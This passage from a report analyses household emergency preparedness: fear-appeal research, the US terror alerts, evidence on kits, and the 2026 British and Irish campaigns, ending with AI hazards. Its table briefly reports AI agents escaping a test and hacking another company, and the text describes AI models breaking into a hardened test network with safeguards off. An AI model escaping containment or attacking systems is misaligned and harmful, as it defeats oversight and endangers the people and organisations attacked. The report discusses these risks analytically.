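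*An Examination of the Effect of Perceived Risk on Preparedness Behavior* (Bourque, Regan and colleagues, 2012), by members of the same team, supplied part of the missing comparison. Perceived risk had no significant direct effect on preparation. It worked largely through what people knew, whether they thought the steps were effective, and how much they sought and discussed information ("milling"). In a summary by START, the US terrorism research consortium that supported the work, the team described perceived risk as possibly necessary for preparation but not sufficient. This is compatible with naming a hazard, provided that the message also explains what to do.

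Studies of other hazards mostly find that beliefs about the protective action matter at least as much as beliefs about the danger. *Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* reports surveys conducted in a petrochemical town from 1995 to 2012, each of 400 residents. By the end of that period, beliefs about the action and about what others expected predicted whether people intended to shelter indoors from a chemical release, while beliefs about the threat did not. *Citizens' Perceptions of Flood Hazard Adjustments*, a survey of 1,115 people in the Netherlands, found that people were more likely to intend to take flood precautions if they thought them effective, but perceived cost made no detectable difference. These findings may not apply to AI, because people who live beside a chemical plant or below sea level already know what threatens them, while most people don't know how AI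 could cut off their water.

All these surveys asked about causes and effects at the same time, so they can't show which came first. People who have stored water may notice when their friends do the same, or may have persuaded them to. They may also remember leaflets that others threw away, and they have a reason to believe that storing water works. Cautious people may also have cautious friends. Any of these would produce a strong association even if seeing others prepare had no effect. Paying prepared households in randomly chosen streets to talk to their neighbours could settle the question, but researchers would have to check people's supplies in person, because people tend to exaggerate how well prepared they are.

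If the effect is real, some AI precautions are at a disadvantage. Neighbours can see sandbags and shutters, but not a family password, which is meant to be secret. A message about cloned voices could get around this by asking people to tell a friend that they have chosen a password.

### The American colour-coded alert

Wood's interviews took place while the United States still used its colour-coded terrorism alert. The government introduced the system in March 2002, with five levels from green ("low") to red ("severe"). It changed the level more than a dozen times but never lowered it below yellow, the middle level. When the government raised the level from yellow to orange, it told the public that an attack had become more likely, but usually not what kind of attack to expect, where it might happen or what a household should do. The government partly answered the first of Lindell and Perry's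 five questions and left people to answer the rest.

In February 2003 the government did tell the public how to prepare. It raised the terrorism alert level to orange on 7 February, and three days later officials advised households to keep supplies including plastic sheeting and duct tape, to seal a room against a chemical or biological attack. Shoppers emptied the shelves of both. On 14 February the homeland security secretary, Tom Ridge, had to tell people not to start sealing their doors and windows.

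Most of these shoppers were doing what the government had asked, though the episode is often told as a story about panic. The advice was specific about what to buy but much less clear about when to use it. Sealing a room makes sense only briefly, when officials report a toxic cloud nearby. Because the advice came with a higher alert level, people could reasonably think they should seal a room immediately. A message about AI could cause the same confusion if it told people to withdraw cash or fill the bath without saying whether to do so now or only after a particular warning.

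After the rush to the shops, the country was still not well prepared. In August 2003 the Marist Institute polled 1,300 adults in New York City and elsewhere in the United States. According to OODA Loop, 81% of New Yorkers feared another attack, but fewer than one in four families had an emergency plan. In Wood's survey, after five years of colour-coded alerts, Americans rated their knowledge of how to prepare for terrorism and protect themselves at an average of 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("nothing") to 5 ("a lot").

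These figures don't show that the alerts failed, because nobody knows how people would have prepared without them. The government was also sending a generic message at the time. Light's *Preparing For The Unthinkable* describes four years and billions of dollars spent telling Americans to be ready for disasters of any kind. The low level of preparation is at least as much evidence against that campaign as against the colour-coded alerts.

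An official task force reviewed the alert system in 2009 and found that it communicated poorly with the public and had lost the public's confidence. In April 2011 the government replaced it with the more detailed alerts described in the first section. But officials seldom know enough about a threat to describe it in such detail. They issued no alerts in the new system's first four years, and in December 2015 they added a looser notice, the "bulletin", for general trends in terrorism. A government that promised to mention AI only when it could name the target and the date might also say nothing about it for years.

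### Do general kits help?

The case for generic messages depends on the assumption that the same supplies help in many emergencies. This is close to self-evident for some supplies, such as drinking water when running water is cut off. It is harder to establish whether the standard household kit improves people's outcomes in disasters, and few researchers have tried.

*Citizen Preparedness for Disasters* (Uscher-Pines et al., 2012) argued that the American approach relied on untested assumptions. Experts had mostly chosen the contents of recommended kits by discussion, without evidence from past disasters. Surveys measured what people had bought and planned because that was easy to count, although nobody had shown that it mattered. The paper also suggested that kits might do harm, perhaps by giving people the confidence to stay at home when officials tell them to leave, or by making them expect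 only a few days of hardship. It presented these harms as possibilities, and had no more data to support them than there was for the advice it criticised.

Their article is an argument, not a systematic review, but later reviewers reached the same conclusion about the evidence. Heagele (2016), in *Lack of Evidence Supporting the Effectiveness of Disaster Supply Kits*, found no empirical test of how well the kits work in the critical period after a disaster. *The Promotion of 'Grab Bags' as a Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy* compares official advice in Canada, China, England, Japan and Scotland, and reports gaps in the evidence on what the bags should contain and whether people pack them. In *Emergency supply kits and medical self-sufficiency*, a study of Hurricane Ian, Rumph, Kieszak and colleagues (2025) wrote that evidence that kits make people self-sufficient was still lacking.

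*Does Preparedness Matter?* (2019) is the most direct attempt to test whether preparing helps. It reports interviews with 1,114 New York households, 21 to 34 months after Superstorm Sandy hit the city in 2012. Having a kit, a plan or a supply of medication did not reduce the risk of bad outcomes. People with an evacuation plan had 2.4 times the odds of saying they hadn't recovered (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.8), and 1.4 times the odds of property damage. People with a supply of prescription medicine had 3.5 times the odds of using mental health services (1.2 to 9.8).

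An evacuation plan is very unlikely to cause damage to a house. People who live near the water have more reason to make a plan and are also more likely to be flooded, and people who keep a stock of medicine are often already ill. Some may have made their plans after the storm, or misremembered when they made them. The outcomes were also a poor test of emergency kits. A kit should make the first few days safer and less miserable, which the study didn't measure, but it can't prevent flood damage and isn't expected to speed up recovery two years later. The study therefore provides no evidence that kits help, and only weak evidence that they don't.

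We can learn more about what households needed from the deaths in Hurricane Sandy. *Differences in Household Preparedness and Adaptation for COVID-19* (Clay and Kendra, 2022) reports that some people drowned because they stayed at home for fear of looting. Others died from falls down stairs, carbon monoxide poisoning from heating appliances, vehicle accidents or electrocution. A torch, which is on every checklist, might have prevented some of the falls. To avoid most of the other deaths, people needed knowledge, such as that looting is rare after disasters or that some heaters can kill people indoors. Dark stairs and makeshift heating would be dangers after a cyberattack on the grid just as after a storm, so a message about either event could include them.

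The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 resembled an attack on the grid more closely than Sandy did, because homes lost power without a storm damaging them. To learn from such an event, researchers would need to know what supplies households had beforehand and whether they used them. They would also need to compare similar homes, so that differences such as illness or a stopped lift didn't distort the result.

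### From one hazard to another

Generic messages also rest on the assumption that people who prepare for one emergency are partly prepared for the next. *Who Prepares for Terrorism?* (Bourque, Mileti and colleagues, 2012) found that few American households had prepared only because of terrorism. Most had a combination of reasons. Lindell and Perry report that people are more likely to adopt a precaution if it is also useful for other purposes. These findings support the all-hazards approach and suggest that a checklist might do better if it named several uses for stored water instead of none.

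But much of this general preparation may be done by people already inclined to it. *The Public's Preparedness* describes a 2011 survey of 1,930 Americans, more than half of whom lived near nuclear waste facilities. The median respondent had taken three of six preparedness steps. Those who had taken more tended to have lived through a disaster, to have distressing memories of major ones and to feel strongly about self-reliance. Results were almost the same near the nuclear sites as in the rest of the country, so living near a specific hazard seems to have made little difference. A generic campaign may therefore mostly reach people who would have prepared anyway.

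Clay and Kendra surveyed 1,020 New Yorkers between May and September 2020, when Covid was still an unfamiliar hazard. About 76% reported having food supplies and 72% had a torch, but only 37% had a plan for isolating or quarantining at home. Households that had prepared in one way hadn't always prepared in another. Essential workers had about a third of other people's odds of having made several plans (adjusted odds ratio 0.35), but they were no less likely to have stocked up once the researchers allowed for other differences. People with little confidence in their own abilities were more likely to have supplies, the opposite of what self-efficacy theory would predict. A single survey isn't enough to establish why.

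In a quarantine, households could use food but had little use for a torch, and most hadn't taken the step that the pandemic specifically called for.

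## National household preparedness campaigns, 2024 to 2026

European governments have centred their advice to households on emergency kits, although few researchers have tested whether kits help. Since 2024 Sweden, Ireland, Britain and the European Commission have urged people to prepare at home for emergencies. Britain's "Be Ready" campaign, which began in October 2026, is the most closely connected with AI. The day before the launch, software developers disclosed serious flaws that researchers had used AI to find, and ministers told the public to expect more incidents of that kind.

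### Earlier campaigns

Britain's best-known earlier campaign dealt with a single hazard. In 1980 the government published "Protect and Survive", which told people how to improve their chances in a nuclear attack. In *Stock up on essentials and ‘Be Ready’ because adversity is coming*, Chebaro recalls that the public was mostly sceptical and few people started digging shelters. This is a columnist's recollection and not a survey, but both models of fear appeals would predict this reaction, because people knew exactly what the danger was and doubted that anything they did at home would save them.

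Roger Hargreaves, who directs the Cabinet Office's emergency-planning secretariat, told a House of Lords committee in July 2026 that before the Cold War ended, Britain had begun to move from preparing for one overriding danger to an all-hazards approach. Officials now give war more prominence again, but treat it as one risk among many (National Resilience Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). When news of the coming campaign leaked in August, an official promised that it wouldn't be "anything like 'duck and cover'", the American campaign of the 1950s and 1960s (Midlane, *Brits Told to Stockpile Water and Tinned Food*, 2026).

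"Be Ready" also had a recent predecessor. In May 2024 Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, launched a website called Prepare and advised every household to keep supplies for three days. The hazards he had in mind included floods, power cuts, cyberattacks and war, but he used a flood to explain the advice. A family with three days of food doesn't have to get to the shops while the water recedes, and the government can concentrate on people who aren't prepared. *Oliver Dowden to tell Brits to stockpile* (Ward, 2024) reports a poll released at the time in which 15% of people had an emergency kit. According to Westminster Brief, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, later told Parliament that the website's advice helps people prepare "regardless of the cause of the emergency".

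Sweden was more open about the worst case. In 2024 it sent households an updated brochure on preparing for crisis and war. Jean Coussins, who chairs the Lords committee, writes that 82% of the people surveyed welcomed the brochure and 63% planned to improve their own preparations (*Ετοιμότητα*, "Preparedness", a column in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, 2026). The figures are encouraging, but they measure approval and plans rather than action. In the petition experiment by Battiston's team, about fourteen times as many people said they would sign as actually signed.

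In 2025 the European Commission advised people throughout the EU to keep enough food, water, cash and other essentials for 72 hours. It was following Germany and the Nordic countries, according to PoliticsHome.

Ireland launched its "Be Emergency Ready" campaign on 28 August 2026. The postal service began delivering about 2.2 million booklets on 21 September. Leitrim County Council expected delivery to take three weeks (*Be Emergency Ready Toolkit Lauched*, 2026). The booklet covers power cuts, flooding and other emergencies. Its checklist includes two to three litres of drinking water per person per day, food that keeps, a torch, a radio, medicines and copies of important documents.

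The Irish news site The Journal found that the government had planned to tell households to be self-sufficient for at least 72 hours but dropped the target because it might cause anxiety. A daily amount of water is of limited use to readers who don't know how many days to plan for, and without a target, an anxious reader may plan for far more than three.

### The launch of "Be Ready"

The British government launched "Be Ready" on 22 October 2026 as the first stage of a three-year campaign. Outlook India's *Is Britain Preparing For A Major Crisis?* reports that more than 500 charities, businesses, religious groups and other organisations joined it. The checklist includes water, food, a torch, a radio, cash, medicines, a charged power bank, blankets, a first aid kit, hand sanitiser, copies of identity documents and a written list of phone numbers. It advises people to check their cupboards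 first, add what is missing during ordinary shopping trips, and review their supplies every six months. According to IBTimes UK, it also advises parents to choose ready-to-feed baby formula because they may not be able to boil water safely during an outage.

The campaign's message is generic. Its website gives severe weather and cyberattacks as examples of what could interrupt essential services, then offers the same advice for all of them. But few people would have seen the checklist without also hearing about particular threats. At the launch the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, spoke of wildfires, winter floods, hostile states, terrorists and increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks on businesses. He also asked how people would manage if their local supermarket's payment systems failed, as Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water* reported.

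Those remarks carried unusual weight because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that almost 70% of websites use. Developers released urgent fixes on 21 October. The flaws were more than a decade old and could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, had found them separately with the help of AI tools, according to NDTV Profit's *Government Websites Go Offline In Europe After Critical PHP Flaws Uncovered*. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions, according to LBC's *Websites around the world taken offline after AI finds ‘critical’ security flaw*.

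In Britain, 32 government services went offline and four more were partly unavailable, according to LBC's *'The most severe flaw in software history'*. Most of the shutdowns were precautions, and Downing Street said no large public-facing services were affected. The government nevertheless presented the incident as a reason to follow the new advice. On the BBC's *Question Time* that evening, Streeting said such incidents would become more common as AI made it easier to get round traditional defences. London Loves Business' *Britons withdraw record amounts of cash as Labour’s emergency warning prompts response* (2026) reports that he also spoke of hostile states, terrorists and organised criminals using AI.

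The incident was a poor illustration of what the kit is for, because homes kept their power and water throughout. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, worried instead that criminals could steal personal data and card details, which bottled water does nothing to prevent. Cash was the item on the list most clearly relevant to the incident, because a shop whose payment system has failed may still accept it.

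Streeting insisted that no particular threat had prompted the advice and told people to be "alert but not alarmed", the phrase the government had used about terrorism in April. Some of his colleagues joked about it. A Treasury minister laughed on breakfast television and admitted stockpiling only coffee, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, recommended Twiglets, a savoury snack. The Week's *‘Be Ready’* quotes a *Times* columnist who couldn't decide whether the ministers' lack of concern was reassuring or a cause for despair. The jokes may have kept people calm, but the most visible people in the campaign were telling the public that they hadn't prepared, and in Wood's American survey, knowing others who had prepared was the factor most strongly associated with preparing.

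### What people thought before the launch

Between 27 February and 11 May 2026, the Cabinet Office surveyed 10,791 adults from online panels and weighted the results to match the UK population. Its *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) found that 13% felt their household was largely or totally prepared for an emergency, 33% felt moderately prepared, and 50% felt slightly prepared or not prepared at all.

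Most people already believed what a campaign would want them to believe:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| There are effective actions people can take to prepare | 74% |
| It is important to prepare even for unlikely emergencies | 69% |
| I am capable of taking action to prepare | 61% |

The first and last of these are close to response efficacy and self-efficacy. Many respondents also perceived a threat. About half thought a disruptive storm was likely to affect their area within two years, 42% expected a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and 35% expected a power cut of three days or more. Under Rogers's and Witte's models, people with these beliefs should have prepared more than respondents felt they had.

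One explanation is that people can agree that effective actions exist without knowing what they are. When asked what might prevent them from preparing further, 23% of respondents said they didn't know enough about what to do. A quarter didn't want to buy products that would go out of date, and 19% didn't want to think about emergencies because they found the subject stressful or worrying. Money was the most common obstacle. A checklist can tell people what to do, but those who find the subject stressful may avoid it.

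Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of people who thought war likely to affect their area rose from 19% to 28%, and the share expecting a terrorist attack rose from 20% to 25%, but the share who felt largely or totally prepared stayed at 13%. People may still have become somewhat better prepared without feeling that way. In 2026, 25% thought they could manage for a day or less if a power cut also stopped their gas and water, down from 32% a year earlier.

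Only 23% of people recalled seeing or hearing information in the past year about preparing for emergencies, and 14% had ever visited the Prepare website. Of those who remembered where they had come across advice, 56% said they had acted on it, as did 74% of the website's visitors. These rates are high partly because people who look up emergency advice are already interested in it, and people who acted on a leaflet are more likely to remember it.

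People recalled both generic and specific advice. Of those who remembered any, about 32% said it was about war, 26% said it covered various emergencies, and 17% said it was about cyberattacks or phishing. Comparing how many people in each group acted would be a rough test of generic against specific messages, though people choose which advice to read, and some recalled more than one kind.

The survey also shows that people's accounts of their own supplies can be unreliable. While 37% said they had enough bottled water for three days, defined as at least nine litres per person, only 4% had that much for everyone at home based on the number of litres they reported. About 60% said they had three days of food that needed no cooking, but 85% reported at least three days of food when the question left out that condition and so allowed dried pasta and rice.

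### What people bought

Shoppers responded quickly to the launch. Worldpanel, which tracks grocery purchases, compared sales in about the first ten days of the campaign with the same period in 2025. London Loves Business reported the sales figures in *Sales of bottled water and tinned food soar after government emergency warning* and *'Not everyone can afford three days of food'*.

| Product | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
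|---|---|---|---|
| Tinned and jarred goods | £58.2 million | £79.5 million | +37% |
| Bottled water | £13.6 million | £22.8 million | +67% |
| Hand sanitiser | £497,000 | £908,000 | +83% |

The equivalent of 400,000 more people a day bought tinned meat, but the typical purchase stayed at around 500 grams. Fraser McKevitt of Worldpanel concluded that more people were adding items from the checklist to their weekly shop and that this "wasn't panic buying". The electronics retailer Maplin sold out of wind-up radios.

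The response was small compared with what the campaign advised. At an assumed price of 40p a litre, the extra £9.2 million spent on bottled water would buy 23 million litres, enough to give nine litres each to about 2.6 million people, or roughly 4% of the population. Some households already had enough water, others may have filled bottles from the tap, and the campaign had told people to build up their supplies gradually. Even so, ten days of much higher sales can leave most households without the recommended amount.

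Cash withdrawals reported after the launch were close to the weekly average and do not suggest a run on the banks. The Journal reported that people took the equivalent of about €1.75 billion (roughly £1.5 billion) out of British cash machines in a single week. In 2025, people withdrew £76.7 billion, or about £1.47 billion a week, from machines on the Link network, which handles most of the country's withdrawals, according to The Independent's *The busiest day for cash withdrawals in 2025* (2026).

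Link's figures show that people withdrew £1.46 billion in one week after the launch, less than 1% more than in the same week of 2025. LBC's *People taking 'extra bit of cash' from ATMs* (2026) reported that this was the first time in 2026 that the weekly total had risen from a year earlier. Withdrawals had been falling by 4.6% a year, and if that decline had continued, the total would have been about £1.38 billion to £1.39 billion. Actual withdrawals were £70 million to £80 million higher, or a little over £1 for each person in the country.

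Many headlines instead reported the average withdrawal, which broke several records. On the first Saturday after the launch, it was about £95, the highest for any Saturday since Link's comparable records began in 2014. People who went out that day withdrew a little more each, but the total withdrawn was 11% lower than a year before because stormy weather kept people at home, according to LBC's *Average ATM withdrawal values jumped to record levels over weekend, says Link*.

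The average was also rising before "Be Ready" became public. During 2025 the number of Link transactions fell by about 8% and their total value by 4%, so the amount per transaction grew by about 5%. In the first week when the average passed £100 outside the Christmas period, it was £100.78, compared with £94.69 a year earlier, according to Dnews' *Ρεκόρ στις αναλήψεις μετρητών στη Βρετανία μετά τις κυβερνητικές συστάσεις για αποθεματοποίηση* (2026). That 6.4% increase is not much more than the existing trend would have produced. Some people probably followed the advice to keep cash at home, but there was no surge.

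### Why the surveys can't be subtracted

In November the polling company YouGov asked Britons about emergency supplies. Its *Three in ten Britons have an emergency stockpile* reports that almost a quarter had bought items for one in the past month. Buying was more common among older people, according to The Journal's *Do you have a stockpile in case of emergencies?*. YouGov's 30% and the Cabinet Office's 13% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the campaign more than doubled preparedness.

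| What people reported | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Household largely or totally prepared | Cabinet Office, before launch | 13% |
| Three days of food that needs no cooking | Cabinet Office, before launch | 60% |
| Three days of bottled water, when asked directly | Cabinet Office, before launch | 37% |
| Three days of bottled water, worked out from litres | Cabinet Office, before launch | 4% |
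| Three days of food and drinking water | Barclays, autumn 2026 | 44% |
| An emergency stockpile | YouGov, November 2026 | 30% |

Preparedness rose or fell by tens of percentage points, depending on which rows one compares. Someone with a cupboard full of tins might truthfully tell YouGov that they have a stockpile and tell the Cabinet Office that they feel only slightly prepared. Someone else might have three days of food without thinking of it as a stockpile. The Barclays figure comes from London Loves Business' *'What if the taps ran dry?'*, which also reports that 22% had enough food but not enough water.

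For a before-and-after comparison, YouGov would have had to ask similar people the same question about stockpiles, in the same way, before 22 October as well. Eastern Eye's *Nearly one in five Britons now keep emergency cash at home* describes an earlier survey for Link, but that survey can't serve as the missing baseline. In it, 47% said they kept tinned goods and only 27% had done nothing to prepare, so by that standard most of the country was preparing before the campaign began. The Cabinet Office could provide a proper comparison by repeating its own questions in 2027, although other events may also have affected the answers by then.

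YouGov's question about recent purchases is more useful because it covers roughly the right month. But people also buy supplies when there is no campaign. In October 2022, when Britons were worried about power shortages that winter, 11% said they had recently bought something specifically in case of blackouts (YouGov, *Have you bought anything in recent weeks, specifically in case of blackouts*, 2022). The newer question covers emergencies of any kind, so the difference between 11% and almost 25% doesn't measure the campaign's effect either.

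The PHP scare is a larger problem. It began a day before the campaign and was in the news at the same time, so any change in behaviour after 22 October could be a response to the checklist, the scare or both. Even repeating the same survey a week before and a week after the launch couldn't have separated their effects.

The checklist seems to have influenced what people bought. Sales of hand sanitiser and wind-up radios jumped, and both are on the list. Someone who had heard only about the software flaws might withdraw cash, but would have little reason to buy either item. People may still have paid attention to the list because of the scare.

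If so, the autumn of 2026 doesn't show how well a generic message works on its own, because British shoppers received the government's checklist in the same week that they saw a vivid threat in the news. In the six fear-appeal experiments that Peters and colleagues analysed, advice changed behaviour only when people also felt threatened. People might buy far fewer tins if a government published the checklist in a month without such news.

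Comparing regions could help separate the checklist's effect on sales from that of the news about the software flaws. The news reached the whole of the UK, but the campaign directed people in Scotland and Northern Ireland to their own websites. If sales rose more in England and Wales, that would suggest the checklist had an effect of its own, though the difference might be small because television coverage crossed those borders. Ireland would allow a better test because its booklets were due to arrive over three weeks, on different dates in different places, and the deliveries should have ended about nine days before the PHP flaws became public. Shops' sales records could show whether purchases rose in each town as the booklets arrived. The evidence from Ireland so far is a report that Dublin shops sold more radios and battery lamps in the weeks after the booklet came out.

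### Anxiety and rumours

The booklet worried some Irish people, and The Journal found many expressions of concern on social media. One person on Reddit found the sudden push "a bit unsettling". Another, on Facebook, claimed to have 500 litres of water. An older person who hadn't received the booklet was very concerned about everyone stockpiling and didn't know what the panic was for. That person had learned about the danger from other people's reactions, without the booklet's advice.

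Later events seem to have made the anxiety worse. There were bomb threats across Europe and outages at Microsoft and the payments company Revolut. After hoax threats forced the broadcaster RTÉ to evacuate its campus, the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, said on its *Late Late Show* that threats were much higher because of advanced technology, and called the booklet "wise counsel". One mother wrote on a parenting forum that his comments had left her very worried about the future, and described the advice as "overwhelming and frightening".

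These comments can't show how common the anxiety was or how long it lasted, because reporters who search social media for worried people will find some. But they do show that a checklist can alarm people without describing any danger. Some readers took the checklist itself as evidence of danger because they thought a government wouldn't send a booklet to every home without a reason.

People who aren't given an explanation may also come up with their own. Some Irish commenters suggested that governments want "fearful citizens". In the United States, messages in 2026 presented a 90-day standard for military bases as advice for households. A number can easily spread without any explanation of whom it applies to or why. A family that believed this advice would think it needed thirty times the supplies that European governments recommend.

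In Britain a member of the *Question Time* audience accused Streeting of "scaremongering". Among Conservatives, Tom Tugendhat called the advice "a perfectly reasonable thing to ask people", while Alicia Kearns accused the government of lecturing the public and neglecting wider security. Neither the sales figures nor the polls measured whether people had become more anxious. The Cabinet Office's question on whether people find emergencies too stressful to think about is the closest to a baseline, and a rise above 19% in the next survey would be a bad sign.

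### How much to tell people

Mark Maguire, an anthropologist at Maynooth University, thinks the way the Irish government wrote its message almost guarantees anxiety. "The message is very unspecific and highly specific at the same time," he told The Journal. The booklet specified exactly what to store but not which threat to store it for, so it was logical for people to wonder. He wanted much more information about the threats.

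Ireland's Department of Defence replied that the campaign covers a range of disruptions, including severe weather, flooding and loss of power, water or communications. That fairly answers the criticism that the campaign named nothing. But only severe weather and flooding are causes, and the other items are effects that households would notice. Telling people that the power may fail does little to explain why the government is raising the subject now.

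Pete Lunn, who heads the behavioural research unit at Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, considers the booklet sensible. He said research suggests a large majority of households see such information the same way, though some people with little trust in government will always suspect a sinister motive. He accepts that a booklet can make unlikely events seem more likely than they are. He thinks this may do no harm, and may even lead people to prepare, as long as it doesn't cause panic. He sees no evidence that it has. Douglas Cubie, a disaster law specialist at University College Cork, compared the booklet to government advice on road and gas safety and didn't think it would cause anxiety.

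Maguire and Lunn disagree less than they appear to, because Maguire predicts anxiety and Lunn denies panic. Disaster researchers have long found that panic is rare, so its absence is little evidence of how many people are anxious. Lunn's own account of how people misjudge small risks explains why some might be. They do disagree about whether naming the threats would have calmed those people or frightened more of them, but neither had evidence comparing a booklet that names the threats with one that doesn't.

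The British government faced the same choice. In July 2026 Angela Eagle, then the security minister, told the Lords committee, "We do not want to frighten people". She also said that the country was in "a darker time", that the government had to get the balance right, and that citizens should know what to do, when and why. Coussins has since quoted the remark about frightening people as proof that ministers were hiding unpleasant facts, but in context Eagle was less evasive than that. According to UK Defence Journal, the government also planned a "national conversation" to inform the public about threats from hostile states, alongside practical advice for households.

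The committee published its report, *Are we ready? Building a culture of resilience*, in November, after a nine-month inquiry. It welcomed "Be Ready" but judged that public awareness campaigns wouldn't be enough. According to The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026), the committee wanted ministers to stop being "squeamish" about emergencies that could trigger one another, including cyberattacks, malicious AI activity and threats from Russia and Iran. London Loves Business' *'Britain is dangerously exposed'* reported that one of the committee's examples combined an AI-driven cyberattack with interrupted water supplies, a biological hazard and the collapse of critical infrastructure. The committee recommended a booklet for every household and an app like the one used in Finland.

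The committee argued that the public would reward honesty with "trust and reassurance, not fear and alarm" (quoted in London Loves Business' *Lords warn 'government appears complacent' over national security*). The committee was more confident than the evidence warrants. Coussins points to the Swedish survey, but people can welcome a brochure about war and still be frightened by it, and nobody compared the brochure with a vaguer one. In the Cabinet Office's survey, 84% of people thought it important for the government to share its emergency plans. This shows that people want the information, but it doesn't show that they would find it reassuring. The fear-appeal experiments show that describing a danger vividly does frighten people, at least for a while.

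Candour could still be the better policy. Frightening people is justified if it leads them to prepare, and officials who hold back to avoid frightening them may lose their trust when something goes wrong. Lucy Easthope, a British expert on disaster planning, praised the calm tone of "Be Ready". A message can be both calm and specific, so a government could satisfy both Easthope and the committee.

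For AI, that would take more than adding "malicious AI" to a list of threats. Readers of such a list learn that the government is worried, but not how the danger would reach them. Streeting's question about the supermarket was more helpful because it named something a cyberattack could break and let people picture themselves at the till. Anyone who then looked at the checklist could see why it included cash.

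## What a household can do about each AI hazard

The British and Irish checklists cover only some of the ways AI could harm a household. People have to look elsewhere for advice on fraud, a hacked account or a lost job.

### Where the advice comes from

Most official advice relevant to AI is hazard-specific and comes from agencies that deal with fraud and computer security. In May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, warned about text messages demanding money for unpaid road tolls. It told people to contact the toll agency through a number or website they know is real, not through the details in the text. In 2023 the FTC had given similar advice about cloned voices, telling people to call the person on their own number and, if they don't answer, to try to reach them through other relatives or friends. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree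 on a secret word or phrase. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has encouraged people to recognise phishing, use strong passwords, add a second login step and update software.

Emergency planners write the kit lists, so people who want to prepare for AI in general must combine two sets of advice. Some writers on AI safety have done this for them. Ben Norman's July 2026 checklist, *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, has three parts:

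- a reusable respirator, with filters, that the owner has learned to use
- better computer security, including a procedure for checking that a relative is who they claim to be
- enough food, water, medicine and other essentials for one or two weeks

This is more than the three days most European campaigns recommend, and few government kits include a respirator. Norman doesn't mention cash, which would be among the most useful items if card payments failed.

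Other writers focus less on emergencies than on how to live while expecting great change. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* recommends spending more time with elderly relatives and assuming that future AI will be able to trace what people do in public today. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares fear of AI to fear of nuclear war during the Cold War and argues that normal life is still worth living.

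No leading AI developer appears to have told households how to prepare for a major emergency caused by AI, though the companies do help professionals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes a programme giving security specialists a model that answers 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for OpenAI's ordinary model. A household would benefit only indirectly, if its bank or power company became harder to attack.

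In October 2026 PJ Media, a conservative American site, reported that AI executives had been rehearsing the "day after" a catastrophe. The same article included Britain's advice to store nine litres of water and a plea from Dan Bongino, a former FBI deputy director, to "Get your stuff today." Curi had originally reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026) that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for a public and political revolt after a disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Curi wrote that their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's exercises cover a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable.

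Many insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. This is a reason to take the danger seriously, but the exercises are not further evidence of it, since companies also rehearse for events they think unlikely. Some security professionals are sceptical. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes one, Greg Notch, who called Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet "far-fetched".

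### Six hazards compared

| Hazard | Evidence that AI raises the risk | What a household can do | Does a generic kit help? | What only institutions can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of power, payments or communications | AI models broke into a well-defended test network | Store water and food; keep a torch, radio and cash | Yes | Secure networks and restore services |
| Impersonation fraud | Americans reported $893 million in AI-related fraud losses in 2025, mostly to investment scams | Call back on a known number; agree a family password | No | Delay suspicious payments and warn likely victims |
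| Account takeover | Attackers use AI tools to try weak passwords on organisations' systems | Use unique passwords or passkeys, a second login step and backups | No | Protect the data they hold |
| Engineered pandemic | AI helps non-experts do laboratory work once beyond them | Keep a respirator that fits, and supplies for staying at home | Partly | Screen DNA orders, detect outbreaks and make vaccines |
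| Job loss | Fewer young people work in the occupations most exposed to AI | Save money and learn new skills | No | Pay unemployment benefits and fund retraining |
| Loss of control of AI | AI agents escaped a test and hacked another company | Press for regulation; use ordinary supplies if the disruption is temporary | Only if people regain control | Test, slow down or shut off AI systems |

The evidence varies in strength from row to row, and so does the help that the household action can give.

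### Where a kit is enough

A generic kit is most useful in an outage. The clearest evidence that AI makes outages more likely comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks by AI models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of the part of the network that held the company's research. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

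Several test conditions made the attack easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's main protections, and that no human defenders were watching. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He expected freely downloadable models to have similar ability during 2027.

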